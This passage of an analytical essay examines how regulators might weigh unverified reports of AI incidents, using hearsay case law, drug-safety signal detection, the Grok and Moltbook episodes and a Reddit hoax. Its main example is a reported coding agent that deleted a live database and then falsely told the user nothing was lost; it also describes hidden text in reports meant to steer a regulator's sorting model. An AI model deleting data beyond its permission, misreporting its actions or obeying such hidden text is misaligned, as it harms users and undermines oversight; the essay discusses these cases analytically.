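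The panel had treated the seriousness of the allegations as a reason to admit the interviews, since the public needed protection from a dangerous doctor. The court accepted that serious allegations need investigating but held that they also make the safeguards more important, because "there is no public interest in a wrong result". The panel was also reassured that untested evidence would carry less weight. The court answered that the doctor might still lose on an accusation that cross-examination would have discredited, and that promising to give the evidence less weight did not make this fair.

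The second answer differs from the approach of the civil courts, which admit hearsay and then decide how much weight to give it. The General Medical Council's rules allow a panel to admit evidence only if admitting it is fair, so the panel must decide whether it is fair before weighing the evidence.

Similar disputes are common in nursing cases. The leading one is *Thorneycroft v Nursing and Midwifery Council* (2014), in which a senior nurse at a residential home was accused of using derogatory language about patients. Fieldfisher's *Hearsay and absent defendants* explains that the decision against him rested on hearsay from two complainants, and that he neither attended the hearing nor had a lawyer there. The panel suspended him for 12 months. According to Counsel's *Thorneycroft v Nursing and Midwifery Council*, the High Court quashed the decision because the panel had not carefully balanced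 the arguments before admitting the statements and had not considered whether the absent witnesses were credible or reliable.

*Thorneycroft* lists what a panel should consider before it admits such a statement. Some of the factors resemble those in section 4, such as why the witness is absent, what the regulator did to bring the witness, and any motive to invent the allegation. The list also includes whether the statement is the sole or decisive evidence, how far the accused disputes it, and how a finding would affect the accused's career. Section 4 covers reliability but not the consequences for the accused, so an official who applied only its six factors would miss half of what *Thorneycroft* requires.

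*White v Nursing and Midwifery Council* (2014) is the closest case to the database report, because it involved accusations from people nobody could identify. Two senior nurses in the emergency department at Stafford Hospital faced charges of falsifying discharge times to make it look as if patients had left within a four-hour target. Six witnesses testified in person. The Nursing and Midwifery Council also produced three anonymous letters of complaint, which the panel admitted because they were not the sole or main evidence.

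Kingsley Napley's *Case Update* (2014) explains why the High Court thought this was wrong. The letters were hearsay, so the nurses could not question the writers. Since the letters were also anonymous, the nurses could not suggest why the writers might dislike them, or look for evidence that contradicted the letters. The court found it "difficult to conceive of circumstances" in which potentially significant evidence that was both hearsay and anonymous would be fair. It allowed an exception for records such as hospital notes. An unknown nurse may have written an entry in a patient's chart, but did so as part of the job, recording what was in front of them. An entry in a company's fault log has the same advantage over a forum post.

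The letters made little difference to the result. Counsel's *White v Nursing and Midwifery Council; Turner v Nursing and Midwifery Council* reports that the court quashed the findings that depended partly on them and otherwise dismissed the appeals. On the critical charges, the panel had stated its conclusion from the live evidence before mentioning the letters. A regulator that has both a log and an anonymous post would be wise to state its conclusion from the log before mentioning the post, so that its decision still stands if a court excludes the post.

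In *El Karout* (2019), according to 2 Hare Court (2019), Mr Justice Spencer held that a panel would have had to exclude the hearsay because the records were poor, because of how the accounts were gathered, and because the hearsay was the sole and decisive evidence. Kingsley Napley notes that parties to such cases had long relied on section 1 of the Civil Evidence Act to admit hearsay and then argued only about its weight. Panels can still admit hearsay, though. In *Mansaray* (2023), the High Court dismissed an appeal by a nurse from a mental health ward even though the absent witness had not signed a statement. Blake Morgan's *Admission of hearsay evidence* treats the case as a practical use of *Thorneycroft*, and Cassells (2023), in *Admissibility of Hearsay Evidence in Regulatory Proceedings*, takes it as proof that *Thorneycroft* still matters.

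Seven months before *White*, the Court of Appeal upheld findings in *Boyd* that were based on statements from three anonymous neighbours. The outcomes differed partly because Boyd's landlord knew who the neighbours were and called the officer who had taken their statements, and because Boyd had admitted some of what they alleged. The rules also differed, since a county court has to admit hearsay under the 1995 Act, while a nursing panel has to ask first whether admitting it would be fair.

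All the discipline cases concern individuals, whereas a developer is usually a company, with lawyers, records and no career to lose. A court might well give a company less protection. But companies also have a right to a fair hearing, and *Bonhoeffer* makes the protection depend on what is at stake, which is a great deal if a company could be fined a tenth of its worldwide revenue because of a stranger's post.

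### A ladder of decisions

The cases support a rough rule that a more damaging decision needs better evidence and fuller disclosure, though no UK statute ranks a regulator's options.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | What the developer should be told |
|---|---|---|
| Record the report | A relevant allegation | Nothing yet |
| Question the developer | Enough detail to make an answer possible | The allegation, the product and the approximate date |
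| Demand records | A legal power, and a reason to think that the records would help | Which records, for what purpose, by when, and the penalty for refusing |
| Warn the public or impose interim limits | Credible evidence of a serious and continuing risk | The proposed step and the reasons for it, in advance if there is time |
| Make a finding and penalise | Proof on the balance of probabilities, after a fair hearing | The whole provisional case and the evidence for it |

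A regulator needs almost no evidence to record a report, because the entry shows only that somebody made the allegation. The entry is useful later, when a second report arrives and an official wants to know whether its author could have copied the first. The regulator should label the entry as unverified. If it publishes the register with developers' names, however, it is issuing a warning and needs the evidence for one.

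Even a report of slight weight can justify putting a question to the developer, because a false report would take up only a few hours of the developer's time. Detail matters more than credibility at this stage. A developer can investigate a plausible hoax that gives a date and a session identifier, but can do very little with a sincere complaint that an agent "went mad last month". The regulator can withhold the author's name, and should make clear that it has not decided whether the report is true.

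Because a company must comply with a demand for records, the regulator needs a power that covers the subject and should be able to explain why these records would help. It should not have to prove the misconduct first, since the records are often the only way to find out whether it happened. Refusal can then be a breach in itself. On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, fined the provider of a pornography site £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for not answering a binding request for information. Ofcom needed no informant to prove the second breach, because it had sent the request itself and received no answer. If a company destroys records to keep them from being used as evidence, a tribunal may also infer that they would have harmed the company's case, as the Legal Action Group explains.

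Warnings and interim limits are the hardest decisions on the ladder, because both delay and haste can do serious harm. A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the report is true, *H* the harm that a warning would prevent if it is true, and *C* the harm that the warning would do if it is false. The warning does more good than harm on average if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

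*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a false warning would cost the developer £1 million, and a justified one would save customers £9 million. The warning is worth giving if the report has more than a 10% chance of being true. If the two sums were equal, the chance would have to exceed 50%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the formula shows why a regulator can properly warn people about something it could not prove. It also favours steps that are cheap to reverse, because they reduce the cost of acting on a false report (*C*).

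This is consistent with *Bonhoeffer* if the regulator treats protecting people and assigning blame as separate decisions. The court in that case refused to let the gravity of the allegations excuse weak evidence. The seriousness of a possible harm is a good reason to investigate quickly and perhaps to impose a temporary limit, but it does not make the accusation more likely to be true. Medical regulation already works this way. A tribunal can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months while an investigation continues, without deciding whether the allegations are true. It must first give the doctor an opportunity to be heard, and it must review the order regularly.

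A regulator that warns the public also has to word the warning carefully. "We have received reports that this agent deletes data" is accurate even if the reports are false, but many readers will take it as confirmation, and journalists will repeat it and attribute it to the regulator. If the warning is based on one unverified post, the regulator should say so or wait.

Before the regulator makes a finding, the developer should have seen everything the regulator relies on. The regulator can edit a document to protect its author, as employers do under the *Linfood* guidance. But if the decisive detail would reveal the author's identity to the developer, the regulator must either disclose it with the author's agreement or leave it out of the case.

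The procedure that fairness requires depends on the question in dispute. In *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981), which the court discussed at length in *Bonhoeffer*, objectors to a road scheme wanted to cross-examine officials about a method of predicting traffic. The House of Lords held that refusing them was not unfair, partly because the question was a technical one about policy, not about anybody's conduct. A regulator writing general guidance on coding agents could similarly use hundreds of untested reports without letting every developer question every author. It would need a stricter procedure to decide that one company's agent had destroyed one customer's data.

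### Where the database report stands

The database report justifies the two lowest steps immediately. An official can record it, write to the poster, and ask the developer whether it knows of such a deletion. In the letter to the developer, the official can say that an unverified public post describes a coding agent that deleted a customer database around a certain date and then told the user nothing was lost.

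The official's power to demand records depends more on the law than on the post. A regulator has only the powers Parliament has given it, and no UK regulator has a general duty to supervise coding agents. But a customer database normally contains personal data, and losing it can be a personal data breach under UK data protection law. The colleague's employer would then have 72 hours from learning of the loss to notify the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The post appeared after two days, so a notification could still have followed. It would have come from a named company with a legal duty to be accurate, though it might still have repeated the colleague's account of what the agent had been told.

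The post does not justify a public warning that names the product. Nothing in it suggests that other customers are in immediate danger, and the official does not know which version the colleague used. The regulator could still remind companies to keep backups and not give agents the power to delete live data, since that advice would be sensible even if the post were a hoax.

The official cannot make a finding against the developer on the post alone. The poster is unidentified and is repeating somebody else's account, so the developer would face the same double handicap as the nurses in *White*. *Welsh v Stokes* shows that a civil court might in principle reach a finding on such evidence, but the untraced motorist in that case was an eyewitness. If the official obtains the session log, the finding can rest on that instead.

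### What AI laws say about outside reports

Legislators have recently written reporting duties specifically for AI, mostly for developers. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", so it cannot wait for proof. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The duty has had little practical effect so far, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

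Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives its signatories between two and 15 days to report, depending on the harm, and also requires them to monitor outside sources. A serious incident under the Act can include serious harm to property, but lawyers could argue about whether a lost database qualifies, particularly if the company had a backup.

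Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may also complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. A company that builds products on another company's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, but must set out the facts and its reasons. None of these provisions sets how much weight an unsupported complaint should get.

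California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to distinguishing between sources. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". A report has to give the date, a short description, and the reasons the incident qualifies. The Office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Officials can therefore set aside a stranger's report, but this rule doesn't cover how they should weigh one they do read. The channel would be no use to the poster anyway, because critical safety incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk.

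New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger. Like California's law, it leaves the officials who receive the report to decide how to weigh the evidence.

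The UK has no dedicated AI statute, so regulators apply their existing powers, with gaps between them. The closest it has to an evidential threshold for outside reports is in employment law. A worker who discloses wrongdoing to a designated regulator gets legal protection only if they reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. This protects an honest insider who turns out to be wrong, but it does not determine how far the regulator should believe them. In all these systems, an official with an unverified report has to find a method for weighing it elsewhere, and could use section 4.

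### From reports about Grok to a formal investigation

The most prominent recent example of a UK regulator acting on outside reports is Ofcom's response to complaints about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, X users, most of them women, complained that other people had used Grok to make pictures showing them without clothes. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to protect users from illegal content.

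These reports were much easier to check than the database report because much of the evidence was public. Anyone could look at a user's request and the picture Grok's account posted in reply. The research group AI Forensics did so systematically. Computer Weekly reports that the group's study drew on 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the last week of December and New Year's Day, and that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". The study had a named researcher and a method others could repeat. It could not show how many of the images were illegal, since a picture of someone in a swimsuit is usually legal.

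Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain what it had done to protect users in the UK. At that point Ofcom had made no finding and had not opened a formal investigation.

Two days later the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that searches for child sexual abuse material and helps to remove it, announced that its analysts had found sexualised and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum (Carroll, 2026, *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok*). The forum's users boasted that they had made the images with Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator. For days members of the public had been sending the IWF pictures they attributed to Grok, but none of those had been illegal.

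The two parts of the IWF's statement deserve different weight. Its analysts saw the images and classify such material for a living, so their judgement that the images were criminal is strong evidence. The claim that Grok made them came from the forum's users, whom nobody could identify or question. Those users presumably knew which tool they had used, and they had no obvious reason to name the wrong one. But people boasting on a criminal forum may exaggerate, and an unnamed person risks nothing by confessing. The IWF was careful to say only that the imagery "appears to have been created" with Grok.

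Some of that care disappeared as the story spread. Carroll opened by writing that the IWF had reported that criminals "have used Grok" to create the images. NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) attributed the claim to the forum's users, and Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) kept the word "allegedly". An official who read only Carroll's first sentence would think the IWF had confirmed where the images came from, although the article later quotes the IWF's more careful wording.

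Even if the forum's users were telling the truth, their claim had limited bearing on Ofcom's case, which was about whether X had protected people from illegal content on its own service. The IWF had found the images on the forum, not on X, and according to Bloomberg Law it had found nothing so clearly illegal from the Grok chatbot on X. The claim was also reported too late to have prompted Ofcom's first contact with X.

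On 12 January, a week after that contact, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation. Its announcement referred to "deeply concerning reports" and said that X had replied by the deadline and that Ofcom had quickly assessed the available evidence. Ofcom did not say how much weight it gave to any particular report. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* states that Ofcom was unsatisfied with X's reply, which is plausible, but Ofcom's announcement does not give this reason. Ofcom was also under political pressure. The Technology Secretary had called for urgent action, and Wiggin's *Online Safety Act* notes that the chair of a House of Commons committee had written to Ofcom to ask what it intended to do.

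Ofcom could open the investigation without accepting any report as true. Its purpose was to establish whether there were reasonable grounds to think that X had broken the law, and Ofcom did not have to prove that Grok had made any particular picture. The Act concerns a platform's systems, such as its risk assessments and how quickly it removes illegal content. A few doubtful reports among many would not have undermined the case for examining those systems.

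By 15 January, before Ofcom had decided anything, X had told the regulator that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* adds that X announced technology to block such images in countries where they are illegal, and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open. That was right, because X's account of its repairs was also untested.

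Ofcom began sending X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the case. Ofcom (2026) described the rest of the procedure in an update on 3 February. If the evidence suggests a breach, Ofcom has to give X a provisional decision with its reasons and evidence, and X can respond in full before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a service, but it described the legal bar as high. Indonesia and Malaysia moved faster and blocked Grok, according to Simmons & Simmons.

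The same update said that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the internet and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, which the forum's users had described. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. The same day, the ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI over their use of personal data. This gap in the Act would also affect the database report, because an ordinary coding agent is neither a social network nor a search engine.

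The public cannot check much of this. When someone requested the records of Ofcom's urgent contact with X under freedom of information law, Ofcom confirmed in its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it had issued no notices of contravention to X or xAI. It withheld the records because the Communications Act 2003 forbids it to disclose information it obtained about a business through its regulatory work. The same rule would reassure a developer asked to hand over logs, but the person who posted the database report might never learn what the developer said.

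Ofcom narrowed the investigation nine months after it began. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), as updated on 14 October, explains that Ofcom had found a fault in X's protections for children. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could still reach pornography behind age gates. X corrected this at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. Ofcom had used its own powers to find the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation and had not been described in them.

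Ofcom went from first contact to a formal investigation of X in seven days, but it has not yet issued a provisional notice. It is now concentrating on X's duties about illegal content. In early December 2026 the case was still open, and Ofcom aimed to publish a further update before the end of the year.

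## Where the comparison with a courtroom fails

An official who applies the section 4 factors to a forum post is relying on an argument from analogy, with three premises and a conclusion:

- Courts and regulators both receive statements whose makers they cannot question.
- Both have to decide fairly what to do about those statements.
- The section 4 factors help courts to do so.
- Therefore the factors should guide regulators too.

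Even if the premises are true, the conclusion holds only if the factors work for reasons that also apply outside court. Factor (c), multiple hearsay, meets this condition because people drop details when they repeat a story, whether or not there is a lawsuit. Factors (a) and (f) work partly because litigants choose which witnesses to call, and nobody made that choice about the database report. "Decide fairly" is also vague. It could mean giving a verdict on Boyd's behaviour in 2010 or setting a policy for every coding agent on the market, and those tasks need different methods.

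### One event or a rate of failure

A court's work is largely done once it decides whether an event happened. A regulator also wants to know how often the agent deletes databases and how to prevent the next deletion. Copying the courts here could do harm. Under *Re B*, a court may predict future harm only from proven facts. A regulator that followed this rule would have to exclude every deletion it could not prove individually from its estimate of how often they happen, and it might not be able to prove any.

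Medicines regulators have a better method. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and health workers report suspected side effects. The scheme also covers medical devices, including software and AI (MHRA, *About the Yellow Card scheme*). People who report a reaction do not have to show that the medicine caused it; "only a suspicion is needed" (MHRA, *The Yellow Card scheme*).

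The MHRA enters the reports in a database and searches it for signals. *Guidance on adverse drug reactions* defines a signal as reported information about a possible causal link between a drug and an adverse event, where the link was previously unknown or poorly documented. A signal usually requires more than one report, and it "is not a confirmed adverse reaction". The MHRA can therefore use a report without deciding whether it is true.

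Staff used to assess every report individually to see whether it contributed to a signal. There are now too many, so software looks for events that come up unusually often with one product. A simple measure, which the MHRA formerly used, is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of this product's reports that mention the event ÷ share of all other products' reports that mention it

Suppose a regulator kept a similar database for coding agents. One agent has 200 reports, of which 20 (10%) mention a deleted database. All the other agents together have 4,000 reports, of which 100 (2.5%) mention one. The ratio is 4, which is a good reason to look more closely at that agent.

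The regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each agent, a figure the study of posts on X lacked. But the ratio does not show how often the agent fails. The Belfast Trust, which runs hospitals in Northern Ireland, gives a similar warning about Yellow Card data, because little is known about how many people took a medicine without a reaction.

Publicity can also hide a signal, which the MHRA calls masking. If a famous deletion by a rival agent brings in 1,000 more reports, deletions rise to 1,100 of the other agents' 5,000 reports, or 22%. The first agent's ratio falls from 4 to about 0.45, although nothing about that agent has changed. Small numbers can create a false signal. An agent with only two reports, one of them about a deletion, would have a ratio of more than 17 in the original database. The MHRA now uses a statistical method that adjusts for small counts.

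Specialists investigate a signal further and consider whether the event would have happened without the medicine, as the Patient Safety Commissioner's *‘The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated’* explains. The same question applies to a report that an AI deleted a database, because people also delete databases without AI. If a medicine's risk seems real, the usual response is a new warning, a changed dose or a restriction on use. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance* describes taking a product off the market as rare.

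Someone who favours the courtroom comparison can reply that reports still have to be weighed after they are counted. The MHRA still reviews individual cases, and a reviewer has to ask who saw the reaction, when they wrote it down and whether they were repeating somebody else. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection of public posts with the Yellow Card scheme, and the comparison supports using the posts to look for trends. But the posts may need case-by-case scrutiny more than Yellow Cards do, because someone posting on X may be hoping for a large audience and a nurse who fills in a Yellow Card has none.

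### Why an inquiry can be worthwhile at 2%

The civil standard, which sides with whoever is more likely to be right, suits a dispute over money because the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. Making a defendant pay £10,000 they do not owe is roughly as unjust as denying a claimant £10,000 they are due. In an inquiry, the harms from the two mistakes are much less balanced.

Suppose an inquiry into the database report would cost £10,000 in staff time, including the developer's. If the agent has the fault, the inquiry has a 50% chance of finding it, and a repair would save other customers £1 million. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, the expected saving is *p* × 0.5 × £1 million, or £500,000 × *p*, which exceeds £10,000 whenever *p* is above 2%. At 10%, far below the civil standard, the expected saving would be five times the cost.

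The figures are invented, and a hoaxer could exploit the reasoning. If the official relies on the report for the size of the harm, a frightening enough story justifies an inquiry however unlikely it is. The official should instead estimate the harm from facts the poster does not control, such as how many companies let the agent work on live databases. A regulator also cannot afford every inquiry that passes this test, so it has to start with those that offer the largest expected saving for their cost.

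Courts, too, require proof on the balance of probabilities only for a final verdict. The applicant in *Hayes* needed a good arguable claim to get an order for information. Judges set that lower bar because the order comes before anyone has decided who is right. The official's letter asking the developer a question comes at the same early stage, so it should not have to meet the test for a verdict.

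### Factors written for litigants

Factor (a) puts pressure on a party who could have brought a witness to court and chose not to. The claimants in *Lawrence* knew where their case was weak when they decided to rely on Burrows's old statement instead of calling him. A judge can reasonably wonder what such a party feared. Factor (f) targets similar tactics. Both give litigants a reason to produce the better evidence, because the judge may otherwise give the hearsay less weight.

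A regulator that merely received the database report has not chosen to hide anyone's identity. Giving the post less weight would not change anyone's behaviour either, since the poster will probably never hear of it.

This objection is correct but matters less than it seems to, because factor (a) refers to what was "reasonable and practicable". Mrs Justice Smith criticised Getty for withholding names it had, but not for failing to supply the names of Reddit users, which it never had. An official can likewise treat the poster's absence as neutral.

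Some of the incentive also exists outside court, for people who send reports regularly. Campaign groups, journalists and researchers will learn what a regulator does with their material, but an anonymous user who posts once will not. If the regulator publishes a form that asks for the date, the product version and whether the sender has questioned the original source, and gives priority to reports that answer these questions, regular senders' next reports are likely to be better.

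### Records in somebody else's hands

Salter could not recreate what happened in Boyd's neighbourhood in 2010, and had to decide from statements and testimony. But an AI model can sometimes repeat its behaviour in a test, and the developer or hosting company may have recorded the original session. An official therefore has less need to judge whether the poster is credible, and may find the post most useful for showing where to look for evidence.

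An incident in April 2026 shows how a report can give investigators something to check. Jer Crane, the founder of a small software company called PocketOS, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Crane identified the agent as Cursor, the model behind it as Claude Opus 4.6 and the hosting company as Railway, and gave the date as 24 April. Crane had an interest in blaming the software, but his post named companies that could contradict it, and an investigator would know which of them to ask for which records. Of these details, the database report gives only a product name.

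A judge in an English civil trial mostly has to rely on the evidence the parties bring. Smith could not send for the 243 million images that Getty had decided not to pursue. A regulator with the right powers could have asked for a sample of them, so it has less excuse for deciding a case on untested posts.

However, records arrive late, if at all, so the official has to make some decisions without them. The official must first decide whether the report justifies demanding records. They may also have to judge a report after the retention period has passed and the log is gone. They are then in much the same position as Salter, with a few statements and whatever the accused chooses to say about them.

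### Reasons for staying anonymous

Judges have mostly dealt with witnesses who wanted anonymity because they feared violence, and they can look for evidence of that fear. Boyd's criminal record made his neighbours' fear easy to believe. Someone who reports an AI system is more likely to be afraid of losing a job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Many have no particular reason for being anonymous, because most people on Reddit use a made-up name whatever they are discussing. An official who looks for fear of violence will usually find none, and might wrongly take its absence as a sign of bad faith.

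A person's reasons for staying anonymous also affect what the official can offer. A neighbour who fears the man next door may be willing to give the landlord her name, as long as the man never learns that she made the report. An employee may fear that telling even a regulator would break a confidentiality clause. UK employment law makes such a clause void so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but the worker may not know that. A regulator entitled to receive such disclosures should explain this in its first message.

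The courts' advice is still useful if the official takes it at a general level. In *Boyd*, Tomlinson asked for a careful look at the reasons for anonymity and did not limit them to violence. The official should likewise check whether the reason explains what the person withholds.

### When a false report costs almost nothing

In January 2026 a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a long confession. The poster claimed to be an engineer at an unnamed food delivery company and said its software gave drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who would accept bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how reporter Casey Newton discovered that the supporting evidence was fake.

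Newton wrote to the account and got a reply within nine minutes. The supposed engineer sent a photograph of an Uber Eats staff badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper marked confidential. The paper supported every accusation in the post, including some unrelated to its subject, and at first it convinced Newton. AI can now produce such a document in minutes, but Newton explained that one would once have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to make.

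Judges and officials rely on the same assumption more often than they say. A detailed report with exhibits seems trustworthy partly because few hoaxers would go to the trouble. Suppose a real deletion leads to an illustrated post 30% of the time, and when there was no deletion, a similar post used to appear 1% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 30. If tools that make faking easy raise the 1% to 10%, the ratio falls to 3, and an identical post is much weaker evidence of a deletion.

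Similar accounts that seem to come from several people also carry less weight. One person with a chatbot can now write ten posts in ten styles, each with its own screenshot and spelling errors, so a lack of obvious copying is weaker evidence that the reports are independent.

The best reply comes from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which warns judges about AI-made text, images and video but adds that courts "have always had to handle forgeries". Their usual remedy is to compare a document with something the forger did not control, and this still works when forgeries are easy to make. Google's own tool detected a hidden watermark in the hoaxer's badge, showing that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company could see that real companies do not write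 papers like the hoaxer's. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, credits AI detectors and communication with Uber for exposing the scheme, though some news outlets had already lent the story credibility.

Courts are better protected against fakes than regulators are. A person who signs a false witness statement risks punishment for contempt of court, while the hoaxer deleted a messaging account and disappeared. Judges also see only a few disputed documents in a case, whereas a regulator may receive thousands in a month. If fakes cut the share of genuine reports from 10% to 1%, the £10,000 inquiry would no longer be worth its cost, and people with real complaints would suffer.

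The answer is to start with a much cheaper step. A £50 message with a one in ten chance of leading to the same £1 million repair, if the fault is real, is worth sending even when the chance of a real fault is only 0.05%. Newton's questions were this kind of inexpensive first step. The supposed engineer could not suggest a colleague to speak to, and left when asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. A frightened employee might also have left at that point, so the departure is weaker evidence than the watermark.

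Regulators who receive many reports may want to use AI to read them. The judicial guidance warns of text that a computer can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Someone could use such text in a report to instruct the regulator's model to rate it as urgent. Anyone using a model to sort reports should check some of its decisions by hand, including some of its rejections.

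### Genuine transcripts of staged behaviour

An authentic record of an AI system doing what a person secretly told it to do is harder to deal with than a doctored screenshot, which is at least false. The social network Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post, produced many such records. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion, declared hostility to humanity and discussed channels where people could not read their messages.

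*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher checked the three most viral screenshots about private channels. Two were linked to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Only the third would be a forgery in the ordinary sense. The other two could pass any test of authenticity and still mislead the official, who needs to know whose idea the message was.

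Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes an MIT Technology Review article, according to which people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments on Moltbook, and even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write configuration files that determine what an agent believes and which subjects it discusses. Owners can therefore set up an agent to manipulate others or send spam, and readers see only what it posts.

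Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents acting by themselves from those prompted by a person. Most ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. A result below 0.5 means regular posting and suggests autonomy, while a result above 1 suggests that a person is prompting the agent.

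Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% seemed autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts had written 32% of all the comments on the site, so similar messages may not come from separate witnesses.

The method is ingenious but not conclusive, because an agent on an unreliable computer will also post irregularly. Li found no significant association between timing and other possible signs of human influence, such as advertising language and details of the owner's account. Li takes this to mean that the signs measure different things, but the result would be the same if timing were a poor guide. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again, provides better support. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours afterwards,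 compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were actively running them.

For the database report, the equivalent worry is that the colleague told the agent to delete the data and deny it, perhaps as a joke. Factor (e), on editing, can cover such hidden instructions, but judges weighing a neighbour's statement about a tenant have not had to consider whether someone programmed the tenant.

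### How much live testimony adds

The comparison also assumes that courts are good at weighing testimony. Judges treat hearsay as inferior to live testimony, which makes sense only if watching and questioning a witness helps them reach the truth.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people had tried to tell lies from truths. These people were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Police officers and judges do no better than students.

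Observers believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, so a favourable impression is only weak evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. If a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a witness is telling the truth, deciding that the witness seems honest raises that chance only to about 54%. Impressions can also be unfair. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with an appearance of incompetence, which counts against a nervous or inarticulate witness. Online, the same bias would favour people who used a chatbot to polish their posts.

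Lawyers can reasonably answer that cross-examination tests what a witness says as well as how they look when saying it. Bond and DePaulo's observers judged statements in real time without special aids. A barrister has documents, knows what the other witnesses have said, and can ask questions whose answers can be checked. Questions also uncover honest mistakes, which a lie detector would miss. If Witness A mistook one of Boyd's visitors for another, no facial expression would have revealed the mistake.

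An official who cannot meet the poster may lose less than a lawyer might fear. Newton questioned the supposed whistleblower entirely by text. The useful answers were about colleagues and documents, and seeing the person's face would not have made them more useful. An official can ask the poster of the database report which tables disappeared and how the colleague noticed, then compare the answers with the screenshot. This is slower than cross-examination and gives the poster time to invent answers, but written answers are easier to check.

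A more basic problem is that the factors may not predict which statements are accurate. Parliament did not derive them from a study of which hearsay statements turned out to be true, and judges seldom discover afterwards whether they were right. Regulators could test the factors, because session logs will sometimes establish what happened. If officials record how much weight they give each report before they see the log, they could find out after a few hundred cases whether prompt reports are more accurate than late ones, and whether a motive to shift blame matters as much as it seems to.

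### Decisions for which the analogy holds

The courtroom is the right model when a regulator must decide whether one company's product did a particular thing on a particular day, and a penalty may follow. Like a trial, that decision concerns a past event and an opponent who is entitled to answer, and a mistake can seriously harm either side.

Factors (a) and (f) then apply in full again, because the regulator has become a party. If it relies on the database report against the developer when it could have obtained a statement from the colleague, it has made the same kind of choice as a landlord who does not call the neighbours as witnesses, and the developer may fairly ask why.

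The factors about timing, repetition, motive and editing are also useful earlier, whenever someone has to judge how far to trust a single report. They help little with estimating how often an agent fails or deciding which of 500 reports to read first. The MHRA's methods and a rough calculation of costs are better guides for those tasks.

Trouble is most likely when officials reuse a report for a different purpose. An official may properly count the database report as one of 40 suspected deletions that together form a signal. If the regulator later wants to fine the developer for that deletion, the earlier count adds no weight to the post, and someone has to test the post itself. The register should therefore record what anyone has done to check each entry.
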